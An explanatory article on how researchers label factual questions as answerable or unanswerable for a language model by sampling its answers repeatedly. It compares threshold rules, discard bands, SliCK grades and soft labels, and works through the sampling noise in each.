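# Labelling questions as answerable or unanswerable for a language model by repeated sampling

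## What the labels say and what they are used for

A language model answers some factual questions correctly every time, others incorrectly every time, and many more correctly only some of the time. To decide which questions a model can answer, researchers ask it each question several times and compare the share of correct answers with a threshold. They label questions at or above the threshold "answerable" and the rest "unanswerable", though many papers use "known" and "unknown" instead. The line between the two groups is the model's knowledge boundary.

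*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is a district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. Suppose a model is asked this question ten times and answers "Punta Gorda" seven times and "Belmopan", the national capital, three times. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) would label the question known, because seven correct answers out of ten are enough. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) would drop it from the data, because seven falls in the discard band between its thresholds of at least eight correct answers for answerable and at most two for unanswerable. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) would label it unknown, because its main experiments require ten out of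 ten. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which spreads its samples over several prompts, would label it known, because it requires only a single match.

The model is the same throughout. It has the same weights and gave the same ten answers; only the researchers' line has moved.

### Success rate and empirical accuracy

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so running the same prompt again can give a different answer.

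The temperature, T, controls how much the sampled answers vary. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the Toledo answer depends on a single token, with probability 0.7 for the token that leads to Punta Gorda and 0.3 for the one that leads to Belmopan. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 the software squares them before rescaling, and Punta Gorda rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. At T = 2 it falls to about 0.60, while greedy decoding always gives Punta Gorda.

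A procedure called the grader then marks each sampled answer "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing it with the gold answer, which is the reference answer that comes with the question. Some graders search the sampled answer for the gold answer as a string of characters, while others use a second language model to compare the two.

With these pieces in place, two quantities need separate names:

- The **success rate** is the probability that the grader marks one sampled answer correct, for a fixed model, prompt, sampling settings and grader.
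- The **empirical accuracy** is the share of the n sampled answers that the grader did mark correct, here 7/10. It is an estimate of the success rate, and with ten samples a rough one.

Cheng and colleagues trace the approach to earlier work that includes *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and used the fraction that were correct as the ground truth for "I know". This let them train without a threshold. A question with 20 correct and 10 incorrect answers went into their training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The four rules above use the same information to give each question a single label or no label.

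A success rate depends on the model, prompt, settings and grader, and changing one of them can have a large effect. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) labelled 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia for five models, with eight samples per question in each of two languages. In a pilot on 200 English questions, the number of facts labelled as known rose from 6 to 30 when they added alternative names to the grader's reference answers. Changing the settings to let Gemma-4-12B reason before answering raised its share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Gekhman and colleagues varied the four worked examples in the prompt before each question, and their model's answer to the Toledo question switched between Belmopan and Punta Gorda even under greedy decoding. "Answerable for this model" is therefore shorthand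 for a result under a particular labelling rule, which consists of the prompt, sampling settings, number of samples, grader and one or more thresholds.

### Unanswerable for a model, unanswerable for anyone, and unsure

A label from repeated sampling applies only to the model that was sampled. Kadavath and colleagues used the test questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, to compare two models with the same size and architecture but different training data. Model A answered 650 questions correctly that model B got wrong, and B answered 826 correctly that A got wrong. Aijaz and colleagues also found, on a larger scale, that models differ in which facts they know. Between models from different families, the sets of known facts had an overlap (shared facts divided by all facts in either set) of only 0.16 to 0.61. The sets of unknown facts overlapped far more, at 0.75 to 0.91,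 partly because most of these obscure facts were unknown to every model.

An inherently unanswerable question has no answer, whichever model is asked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of such questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts, working independently, all judged unanswerable. Some have no scientific consensus on the answer ("Are we alone in the universe...?"), some ask for guesses about the future, and others depend on personal taste, philosophy, or a calculation with too many unknowns. These questions have no gold answer to grade a reply against, so the success rate is undefined. The right response is to say that the question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines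 20 similar datasets, which also cover questions with false premises or missing details.

SelfAware also labels 2,337 questions "answerable". Yin and colleagues took them from existing question sets, reasoning that Wikipedia holds the answers and that models train on Wikipedia. These questions are answerable in principle, but GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of those it was tested on. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates what is answerable in principle from what a given model can answer, using the terms "model-agnostic unknown" and "model-specific unknown" knowledge. It adds a category for facts that a model produces under some phrasings of a question but not others.

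Unsureness, by contrast, is how widely a model's answers, or its probabilities, spread out, and it can be measured without a gold answer. If the model had answered "Belmopan" all ten times, it would have looked perfectly sure but had an empirical accuracy of zero. Wang and colleagues collected 500 questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A detection method that treats agreement between samples as a sign of knowledge classified none of them correctly. In the seven-of-ten case, the model is unsure but usually right.

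A single paper can involve all three notions. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) draws the boundary of one particular model by its unsureness, measured as the entropy of its responses, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. The paper then checks the measure on three human-written datasets of inherently unanswerable questions and their answerable counterparts, where it flags between 56.5% and 78.2% of the unanswerable ones. Even a good score on these datasets would not show whether the measure finds ordinary facts that the model lacks.

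### From question set to label

The steps from question to label are much the same across papers. Cheng and colleagues' version shows them clearly, since they wanted the simplest possible training data for the reply "I don't know":

1. **Questions with gold answers.** They took the 87,622 training questions of TriviaQA.
2. **Sampling.** For each question they drew ten answers from the model they meant to train, Llama-2-7b-chat.
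3. **Grading.** A string match checked whether the gold answer appeared in the reply. They cite earlier work in which this check agreed with human markers about 90% of the time on a part of TriviaQA.
4. **Threshold.** They computed the empirical accuracy and compared it with a cut-off, which they set at 1.0.
5. **Label.** A known question went into the training data with one of the model's own correct answers. An unknown question went in with a fixed sentence of refusal.

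When they ran held-out TriviaQA questions through the same steps, 45.05% came out known and 54.95% unknown.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states that reference answers are used only in grading, to construct the labels, and are never included in the model's input. Otherwise a method could learn to read off the answer, when its purpose is to handle questions that come without one.

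Some questions get no label, even when the rule has no discard band. Aijaz and colleagues exclude any question for which fewer than half the samples are usable. With reasoning turned on in Gemma-4-12B, this removed 7.2% of the Arabic questions and 8.0% of the English ones, because the model reached its token limit before it finished reasoning.

### What the labels are for, and what a wrong one costs

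Label noise occurs when chance in the sampling gives a question a different label from the one the same thresholds would give if the success rate were known exactly. A label can also mislead when the success rate itself does not measure what it is meant to, for instance because the grader rejects a correct answer that is spelled differently. How much either problem matters depends on how the labels are used.

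**Training a model to decline.** When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on their labels, it either answered correctly or rightly refused 74.75% of test questions, compared with 66.93% when they only told it in the prompt to admit ignorance. But the share it answered correctly fell from 37.36% to 28.57%, and it refused another 19.24% that were labelled "known". Questions wrongly labelled "unknown" push in this direction, since they train the model to refuse questions it can answer. Cheng and colleagues in effect tested this by training the same model on labels made for two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. Correct answers dropped to 18.35% and 8.85%, and refusals of known questions rose to 27.68% and 36.37%. Part of this change comes from the larger number of "unknown" labels in those sets, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mismatched labels.

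The opposite mistake teaches a model to assert things it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it had never produced correctly, until it had memorised them. Its accuracy then fell to 55.8% on the easiest test questions, which it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. A model trained for equally long on a natural mix of known and unknown facts scored 95.5% on the same questions. This is an extreme case because every training example was unknown, and the effect should be weaker for Cheng and colleagues, who train on the model's own correct answers.

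Other training methods may tolerate some labelling errors. In CASAL, Yang and colleagues average the model's internal activations over the known questions and over the unknown ones, and use the difference to steer the model towards answering or declining. If a fraction *a* of the "known" set and a fraction *b* of the "unknown" set are mislabelled at random, the difference shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* of its original size but keeps its direction. With a tenth of each set mislabelled, four fifths of the difference remains. Mistakes that cluster on one kind of question, such as names with several spellings, would also change its direction.

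**Training and scoring detectors.** A detector is a method that predicts, without access to the gold answer, whether a model can answer a question. In GRADE, for example, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the label from signals inside the model. A detector trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce them, and wrong labels in the test set distort its score. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a perfect detector gets only 90% accuracy, and a worse detector that has learned the grader's consistent mistakes can score higher.

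Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that errors in training labels significantly hindered detectors when the errors depended on the example rather than occurring at random. They studied a different task, in which models wrote answers from supplied documents. But a string-matching grader's errors also depend on the example, so there is reason to expect the same problem with answerability labels.

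**Checking a model's reports of its own knowledge.** In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. They score how well the two sets of replies match with a measure from psychology, d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of "yes" replies among questions the model answered correctly, the false alarm rate is the share among those it got wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that replies "yes" equally often in both groups scores zero. Their figures for GPT 5.2 imply a hit rate of about 95% and a false alarm rate of about 77%, which gives a d′ of 0.94.

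This test labels each question from one direct answer. On the Toledo question, a "yes" from the model that gets it right seven times in ten would count as true or as a false alarm depending on whether the sampled answer was correct. Grading errors matter most when the model is strong, because the group of questions that determines its false alarm rate is small. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, which left only 7.32% in that group. If the grader had wrongly rejected good answers to two questions in every hundred, those would make up more than a quarter of the group, and each truthful "yes" among them would count as a false alarm.

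## Rules for turning repeated answers into a label

Suppose a grader marks k of a question's n sampled answers correct. A rule with a single threshold labels the question answerable if k is at least some number m. Papers usually give the threshold as a share of correct answers, such as 0.7, but k is a whole number, so n samples can produce only n + 1 different shares. With five samples these are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a threshold of 0.7 gives the same labels as a threshold of 0.8. In general, n samples allow n different rules (m = 1 to n).

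### One answer decides

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the one-sample rule to teach models to say whether they are sure. The researchers ran the model once over the training questions and compared each prediction with the gold answer. They put questions with a match in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. Each training example then contained the question and the gold answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

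Labelling a question from a single run treats the model as knowing the answer if it gets it right when asked. This is close to what a user experiences, since most people ask a question once. It also requires only one run per question, the fewest possible. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose R-Tuning because it is widely adopted, and used a refusal such as "I don't know" as the training target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

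Labelling a question from a single sampled answer is least reliable when the model answers it correctly half the time, because either label is then equally likely. Greedy decoding makes the label repeatable, but an answer only slightly more probable than the alternatives then counts the same as one with nearly all the probability.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-U, that needs no gold answers to split the questions. It samples ten answers at temperature 0.7 and computes their entropy,

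u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer a. The half of the questions with the highest entropy become "uncertain". For the Toledo question, seven "Punta Gorda" and three "Belmopan" give u = 0.61. Seven "Belmopan" and three "Punta Gorda" give the same 0.61. So the variant measures unsureness and not success, and it puts half the questions in each set however strong the model is.

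Even so, R-Tuning-U generally beat the one-answer version on average precision, a score that is high when a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. Ten ungraded answers may contain more information about a question than one graded answer. The comparison also changed the sizes of the two sets, so it cannot show why R-Tuning-U did better.

### At least one, a fixed share, or all

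In BARREL, Yang and colleagues write K different prompts, each with worked examples, and sample L answers with each. They label a question known if any of the K × L answers matches the gold answer. They use this rule because they distinguish knowing a fact from telling it. A model that gives the correct answer even occasionally probably has the fact stored, and training could make it give that answer more reliably. Labelling the question unknown would instead train the model to refuse it.

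That argument works best when the right answer is hard to guess, as with the name of a small town, and is weaker when a question has only a few plausible answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also produce the wrong label when a model is undecided between two specific options, and that some of their training labels are wrong as a result.

A stricter rule requires a fixed share of the samples to be correct. When Kadavath and colleagues needed yes-or-no labels to score their predictors, they counted a question as known if more than half of its 30 samples were correct. If the success rate were known exactly, no other yes-or-no label would match the grade of the next sampled answer more often. They sometimes lowered the cut-off to 0.25 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which their model did poorly, because few problems had a share above 0.5 and they needed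 enough positive examples. As a result, "known" has different meanings on different datasets in the same paper.

A share other than one half can still have a principled basis, namely the cost of mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a correct answer 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0. If the success rate is p, answering has an expected score of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

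so answering beats abstaining when p is above τ. A threshold of 0.5 treats one mistake as cancelling one correct answer. At 0.8 a mistake cancels four, and at 0.1 it cancels only a ninth of one. Someone who can say how bad a wrong answer is can work out the threshold from that.

No such calculation prevents a model from passing by guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite (non-prime) integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four and would easily pass a majority rule.

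The strictest rule, used for the main dataset of Cheng and colleagues, requires every sample to be correct. It treats knowledge as reliability, which has some support in ordinary usage, since we would not normally say that someone knows a capital if they name the wrong city three times in ten. It also keeps doubtful cases out of the "known" set. However, a single wrongly rejected answer can change the label. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, independently, then 18% of the questions that the model always gets right would fail a ten-out-of-ten rule. Under the at-least-one rule, a single wrongly accepted answer can change the label. Real grading errors are less independent because a model often repeats the same wording, so they would affect fewer questions but more samples per question.

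Unlike a rule that requires a fixed share of correct answers, both extreme rules also change with the number of samples, n. "At least one correct" is a threshold of 1/n, so it becomes looser as n grows. A question with a success rate of 0.05 has a 40% chance of passing with ten samples and a 99% chance with 100. "All correct" becomes stricter as n grows. A question with a success rate of 0.95 passes 60% of the time with ten samples and less than 1% of the time with 100. Two papers that both count a single correct answer as knowledge may therefore be using very different rules if they use different numbers of samples.

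### Two thresholds and a discard band

A researcher who mainly wants clean examples can refuse to label the middle. For CASAL, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) draw ten answers to each question. A question is known if at least seven are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong, so questions with four, five or six correct answers drop out. (The paper's algorithm states the rule this way. A sentence in its main text garbles the second half, calling a question unknown "if less than 3 are incorrect".)

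The rule implies that a model clearly knows the answers to some questions, clearly doesn't know the answers to others, and falls somewhere in between on the rest. Yang and colleagues want the model to abstain only where it lacks the knowledge and to answer only where it is consistently correct, and they say the band between the two reduces ambiguous cases near the boundary. The band suits their steering method, which uses the difference between the two sets' average activations, because putting middling questions in either set would probably bring those averages closer together.

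A discard band is harder to defend in a test set because a deployed model has to handle every question it receives, including those a researcher would have dropped.

### One bank of questions under seven rules

An invented bank of 1,000 questions shows how far these rules diverge. Suppose we know the model's success rate on every question:

- 300 questions have a success rate of 0.05
- 200 have 0.3
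- 200 have 0.5
- 150 have 0.7
- 150 have 0.95

If the samples are independent, the number of correct answers out of ten follows a binomial distribution. For a question with a success rate of 0.7, the chance of at least eight correct answers is

45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38,

so about 57 of the 150 questions in that group would pass a threshold of eight. Adding up the five groups gives the expected result for the whole bank. The last two columns give the average success rate of the questions that end up under each label.

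| Rule | Answerable | Unanswerable | Dropped | Success rate of "answerable" | Success rate of "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 42% | 58% | none | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| At least 1 of 10 | 81% | 19% | none | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 45% | 55% | none | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 22% | 78% | none | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| All 10 | 9% | 91% | none | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| At least 7, at most 3 | 28% | 47% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
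| At least 8, at most 2 | 22% | 38% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The answerable share runs from 9% to 81% for the same model and questions, depending on the rule. Even rewording the majority rule to require more than half of the ten answers to be correct, instead of at least half, would lower the share from 45% to 36%.

Raising a single threshold lowers the share of wrong answers in the answerable group but raises the share of correct answers in the unanswerable group. Under the all-ten rule, 37% of the model's answers to the "unanswerable" questions would still be correct. Those questions make up so much of the bank that a model that learned to refuse exactly these would lose 79% of all its correct answers. Under the at-least-one rule, it would lose fewer than 3% of its correct answers but still give 70% of its wrong ones.

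The discard band is the only method in the table that improves both groups at once. Compared with a single threshold of eight, thresholds of eight and two leave the answerable group unchanged and lower the unanswerable group's average success rate from 0.30 to 0.11. This requires discarding 40% of the question bank, including 394 of the 550 questions in the three middle groups.

These shares depend on the invented mix of success rates. If the questions were all either very easy or very hard, most rules, though not the two extreme ones, would give nearly the same labels.

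### SliCK: four grades of knowledge

Another option is to keep the questions with mixed results and give them their own labels. Gekhman and colleagues do this in SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They needed to know which facts were new to a model before they fine-tuned it, and a yes-or-no label seemed too coarse.

Their model was PaLM 2-S, a base model not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt had to show the expected format. For each type of question, they made ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples of the same type. For instance, each prompt for "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" gave four other people's occupations in question-and-answer form. With each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, for a total of ten greedy and 160 sampled answers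 per question. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the gold answer.

This estimates the share of greedy answers and the share of sampled answers that are correct. These two estimates define the four categories. The shares in the last column are for the 81,700 training questions.

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example question and gold answer | Share |
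|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct, some wrong | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

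The labels depend mostly on greedy decoding. The ten greedy answers can differ only because the worked examples differ. A fact is HighlyKnown if the greedy answer is right whichever examples precede the question. It is WeaklyKnown if the right answer has some probability but is never the greedy answer. Gekhman and colleagues emphasize greedy decoding because they think a model that knows a fact should predict it consistently.

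The 160 sampled answers serve only to separate WeaklyKnown from Unknown. A question with one correct sample falls in the same category as a question with 60. The line between Known and Unknown is therefore the at-least-one rule again, which BARREL takes from this paper. With 160 samples, this rule is very lenient. A question with a success rate of just 0.01 under every prompt would still have about an 80% chance of counting as Known.

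Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. There is some reason for caution in their counts, because some right answers may be lucky guesses. Only 5% of questions of the form "Which country is [E] located in?", where [E] stands for a name, were labelled Unknown, compared with 54% for "Where was [E] educated?" Models may well have learned more about countries than about people's schooling. But there are also far fewer countries than schools, so guessing is more likely to produce the right country at least once in 170 attempts.

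#### Do the categories predict anything?

There is no independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues tested the categories by fine-tuning the model on several sets of 6,142 questions and measuring its accuracy on test questions from each category. The training and test facts had no people, places or other items in common, so the model could not learn the test answers during fine-tuning. If the categories reflect what the model knows, accuracy should fall from HighlyKnown to Unknown.

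The model was fine-tuned on the natural mix of categories until its accuracy on separate development questions peaked. It then scored 98.0% on HighlyKnown questions, 67.6% on MaybeKnown, 14.1% on WeaklyKnown and 1.8% on Unknown. The order of the categories was the same for all five training mixes tested, at both stopping points, and accuracy on Unknown questions never rose above 3.2%.

This is good evidence that the grades reflect something stable about how easily the model can produce an answer. It is weaker evidence about grading errors, because exact match marked the answers both times. If a model always phrases a correct answer differently from the gold answer, the question is labelled Unknown before fine-tuning, and the answer can be marked wrong again afterwards. When Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 rejected predictions, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the gold answer, and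 four were more general or more specific than it. All of this evidence comes from a single model.

The fine-tuning results give a reason to keep questions from the middle band. Training only on HighlyKnown questions gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, while training only on MaybeKnown questions gave 43.6%. The gain came mostly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown ones. So the questions that a discard band would remove can be the most useful for teaching a model to use what it has stored. But the experiment trained the model to answer, and the best examples for teaching it when to refuse could be different.

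#### Comparison with P(True)

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a score that Kadavath and colleagues developed for a model's own answers. The model receives a question with a proposed answer, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Gekhman and colleagues used the gold answer as the proposed answer and labelled the question unknown if the score was below a cut-off.

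The fine-tuned model was tested on the questions that SliCK and P(True) each labelled unknown, using P(True) cut-offs across the whole range. When both methods labelled a similar share of questions unknown, the model was much more accurate on the P(True) group, which means that group contained more questions the model could answer. SliCK got worse with fewer than ten prompts, as the fine-tuned model then answered more of the questions SliCK had labelled "Unknown" correctly.

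They call the comparison preliminary, and it favours SliCK in one respect. The outcome is whether the model can produce the answer, which is what SliCK measures, while P(True) measures whether the model recognises an answer that someone else supplies. A model might recognise an answer it can't produce, just as a student can often pick the right name from a list without being able to recall it.

#### Reuse in 2026

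Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, applied SliCK to newer models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran each question 20 times, each time with three random worked examples, and kept only two of the four grades, HighlyKnown and Unknown, as labels. Of their development questions, 46.6% were HighlyKnown, 15.8% were Unknown, and 37.7% were in the two grades they set aside.

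One reason to require a correct answer under every prompt is to measure how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. If the model loses a fact that it used to get right under every prompt, the new training is the likely cause, whereas a fact that it only sometimes got right may have been known unreliably before the training.

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues report results for the facts they had set aside. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points and on MaybeKnown facts by about 21 points, with the latter falling from roughly 64% to 43%. Training only on HighlyKnown facts protected both categories, but accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped to 4–5%, whereas it stayed near 14% under ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that training on easily recalled facts may make the harder ones less accessible.

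The same training helped one kind of "known" fact and harmed another. A study using the at-least-one rule would have given all three kinds the same label and reported only the average effect.

### Setting no threshold

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the choice during training by using the proportion itself, so 20 correct and 10 wrong answers gave 20 "I know" copies of a question and 10 "I don't know" copies. Suppose the model predicts a probability q that it knows the answer. With the usual training loss, these 30 copies together contribute

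−20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 20/30. The copies are thus a simple way to set a target of two thirds, often called a soft label. A majority rule would have given the question the single label "I know", and the loss would have pushed q towards 1, exactly as for a question with 30 correct answers out of 30.

The soft label keeps the difference between those two questions and is less sensitive to chance. Going from 15 to 16 correct answers flips a majority label but moves a soft label by only one thirtieth. On trivia questions like those used in training, the resulting predictions were well calibrated, meaning that among questions given a probability near 70%, about 70% of sampled answers would be correct.

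A user who keeps a probability, such as two thirds, instead of a label still needs a threshold later to decide whether the model should answer. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, needed cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.25 to measure how well their predictions separated known from unknown questions. Proportions are also awkward for teaching refusal directly. If a training set paired the same question 20 times with an answer and 10 times with "I don't know", the model would learn to refuse it at random about a third of the time.

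Putting off the decision can be an advantage, because different users can then choose different thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* does this with a separate selector that judges individual answers. Qwen3-14B produced one greedy and three sampled answers to each of 2,000 training questions. The selector was trained on whether each of the 8,000 answers was correct, and the questions themselves were never labelled. In use, the system shows an answer only if the selector's estimated probability that it is correct is above the user's threshold.

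On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, while a filter based on the original model's P(True) score answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. On a second question set, NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the filter but scored below a system that always abstains. A threshold chosen at the time of use is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to, and these had been calibrated on TriviaQA.

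Training by reward can also set a threshold implicitly. After the stage that uses its known and unknown labels, BARREL has a second stage that doesn't need them. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With success rate p, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is above 0.25. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed reward for refusal ties the model to a fixed confidence threshold. The two stages therefore encourage opposite behaviour on some questions. A question with a success rate of 0.1 will probably count as known in the first stage if there are enough samples, so the model learns to answer it, but in the second stage refusing gives a higher average reward.

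## How many samples a label needs

The count behind a label depends partly on luck. Suppose that each of a question's n samples is correct with the same probability p, the success rate, and that the samples are independent. The chance that at least m of them are correct is then

P(K ≥ m) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n,

where K is the number of correct samples and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The assumptions are reasonable when a researcher sends one prompt repeatedly at a temperature above zero. They fail under greedy decoding, where a second run adds almost no information.

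For ten samples and a threshold of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Success rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two separate runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 2% |

A question with a success rate of 0.7 is therefore about equally likely to be labelled answerable or unanswerable. The typical error in its empirical accuracy is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.14 for p = 0.7 and n = 10, or more than one answer in ten. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many samples.

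### Noise gathers near the threshold

The invented bank from the previous section has 1,000 questions, with success rates of 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95. With ten samples and a threshold of eight, about 70 questions (7%) get a different label from the one their true success rate implies, and 57 of them have a success rate of 0.7. Most of the errors are questions wrongly labelled answerable. Of the 217 questions that pass, 69 have a success rate below 0.8, so nearly a third of the "answerable" labels are wrong.

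A bank with only the easiest and hardest of these questions would have under 1% wrong labels, and a bank with only the 0.7 questions would have 38%. So the share of wrong labels in a dataset depends on how many of its questions lie near the threshold, as well as on the number of samples.

In real data, some success rates will lie closer to the threshold than any in this bank. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten samples per question would mislabel about 11% of questions, and forty would mislabel about 5%. More samples narrow the range of success rates where errors are likely but never eliminate it.

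*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how reliable pass rates are on a task where a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. It splits 48 answers to each prompt into six blocks of eight and compares the pass rates between blocks. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in pass rates that reflects real differences, is 94% to 96% over all criteria. For the criteria the paper classes as uncertain, reliability is only 71% to 72%, and two blocks give opposite majority verdicts on 26% to 32% of them. A dataset can therefore have high overall reliability even when its borderline labels are poor.

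With a discard band, many of the questions that would have been mislabelled are dropped instead. In CASAL, Yang and colleagues label a question "known" if at least seven of ten sampled answers are correct, label it "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and drop it otherwise. A question with a success rate of 0.7 then has a 65% chance of being labelled "known", a 34% chance of being dropped and only a 1% chance of being labelled "unknown". The band works less well at a success rate of 0.5, where 17% of questions are still labelled "known" and 17% "unknown" by chance.

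*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing training questions for teaching Qwen3-8B to abstain. Its score combines how well the model answers questions it knows with how well it refuses the rest. On TriviaQA, R-Tuning, which splits questions by whether a single answer is correct, scored 75.0. Removing borderline questions, so that only those with ten correct or ten wrong answers out of ten remained, raised the score to 76.2.

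Their own method fits a linear classifier, or probe, to the model's internal activations and trains on the quarter of questions farthest from the probe's boundary between known and unknown. This scored 77.6, while training on the nearest quarter scored 73.2, so training on borderline questions does seem to lower the score, but by a few points. The test labels also depend on whether the untrained model answered correctly and aren't filtered for consistency, so noise in them may hide part of the benefit of avoiding borderline questions.

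### When every sample is wrong, or every sample is right

A question with no correct samples looks like a clear case of ignorance. But the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be substantial even when p is well above zero. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

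The bound is 31% for eight samples, 26% for ten, and about 10% for 30. For the 160 sampled answers that Gekhman and colleagues collect in SliCK, it is 1.9%. The same calculation works in reverse for a perfect score, so ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%.

The bound is a worst case because it uses only one question's samples. In the invented bank, about 97% of the questions with no correct answer in ten samples have a success rate of 0.05, because many questions have that rate and the model seldom answers them correctly. A researcher who knows the mix of success rates can therefore be more confident than the bound suggests that a question with no correct samples has a low success rate, but still can't conclude that the rate is zero.

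Fresh samples often turn up answers that the first batch missed. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model made 128 new attempts at each problem it had failed in every filtering sample, and it solved about 19% of them at least once. Even 256 samples leave some doubt. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a base model solved none of 265 problems in 256 attempts each. After further training, the model solved 70 of them in one evaluation, but 43 of those 70 were solved by only one sample each. Training may have taught the model something about those 43 problems, or the model may just have been luckier in the second batch.

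For some tasks, when none of the sampled answers is correct, the model's true success rate is close to zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed a public release of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 140 programming problems. The model never solved 87 of the problems, which puts its success rate on each of them below about 0.03%.

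These rare successes matter most under an "at least one correct" rule. A question with a success rate of 0.05 produces at least one correct answer in 34% of eight-sample runs, so a third of such questions count as known. In the invented bank, the share of questions labelled answerable depends on the number of samples as follows:

| Samples per question | At least one correct | At least 80% correct | All correct |
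|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 81% | 22% | 9% |
| 40 | 96% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 15% | 0.1% |

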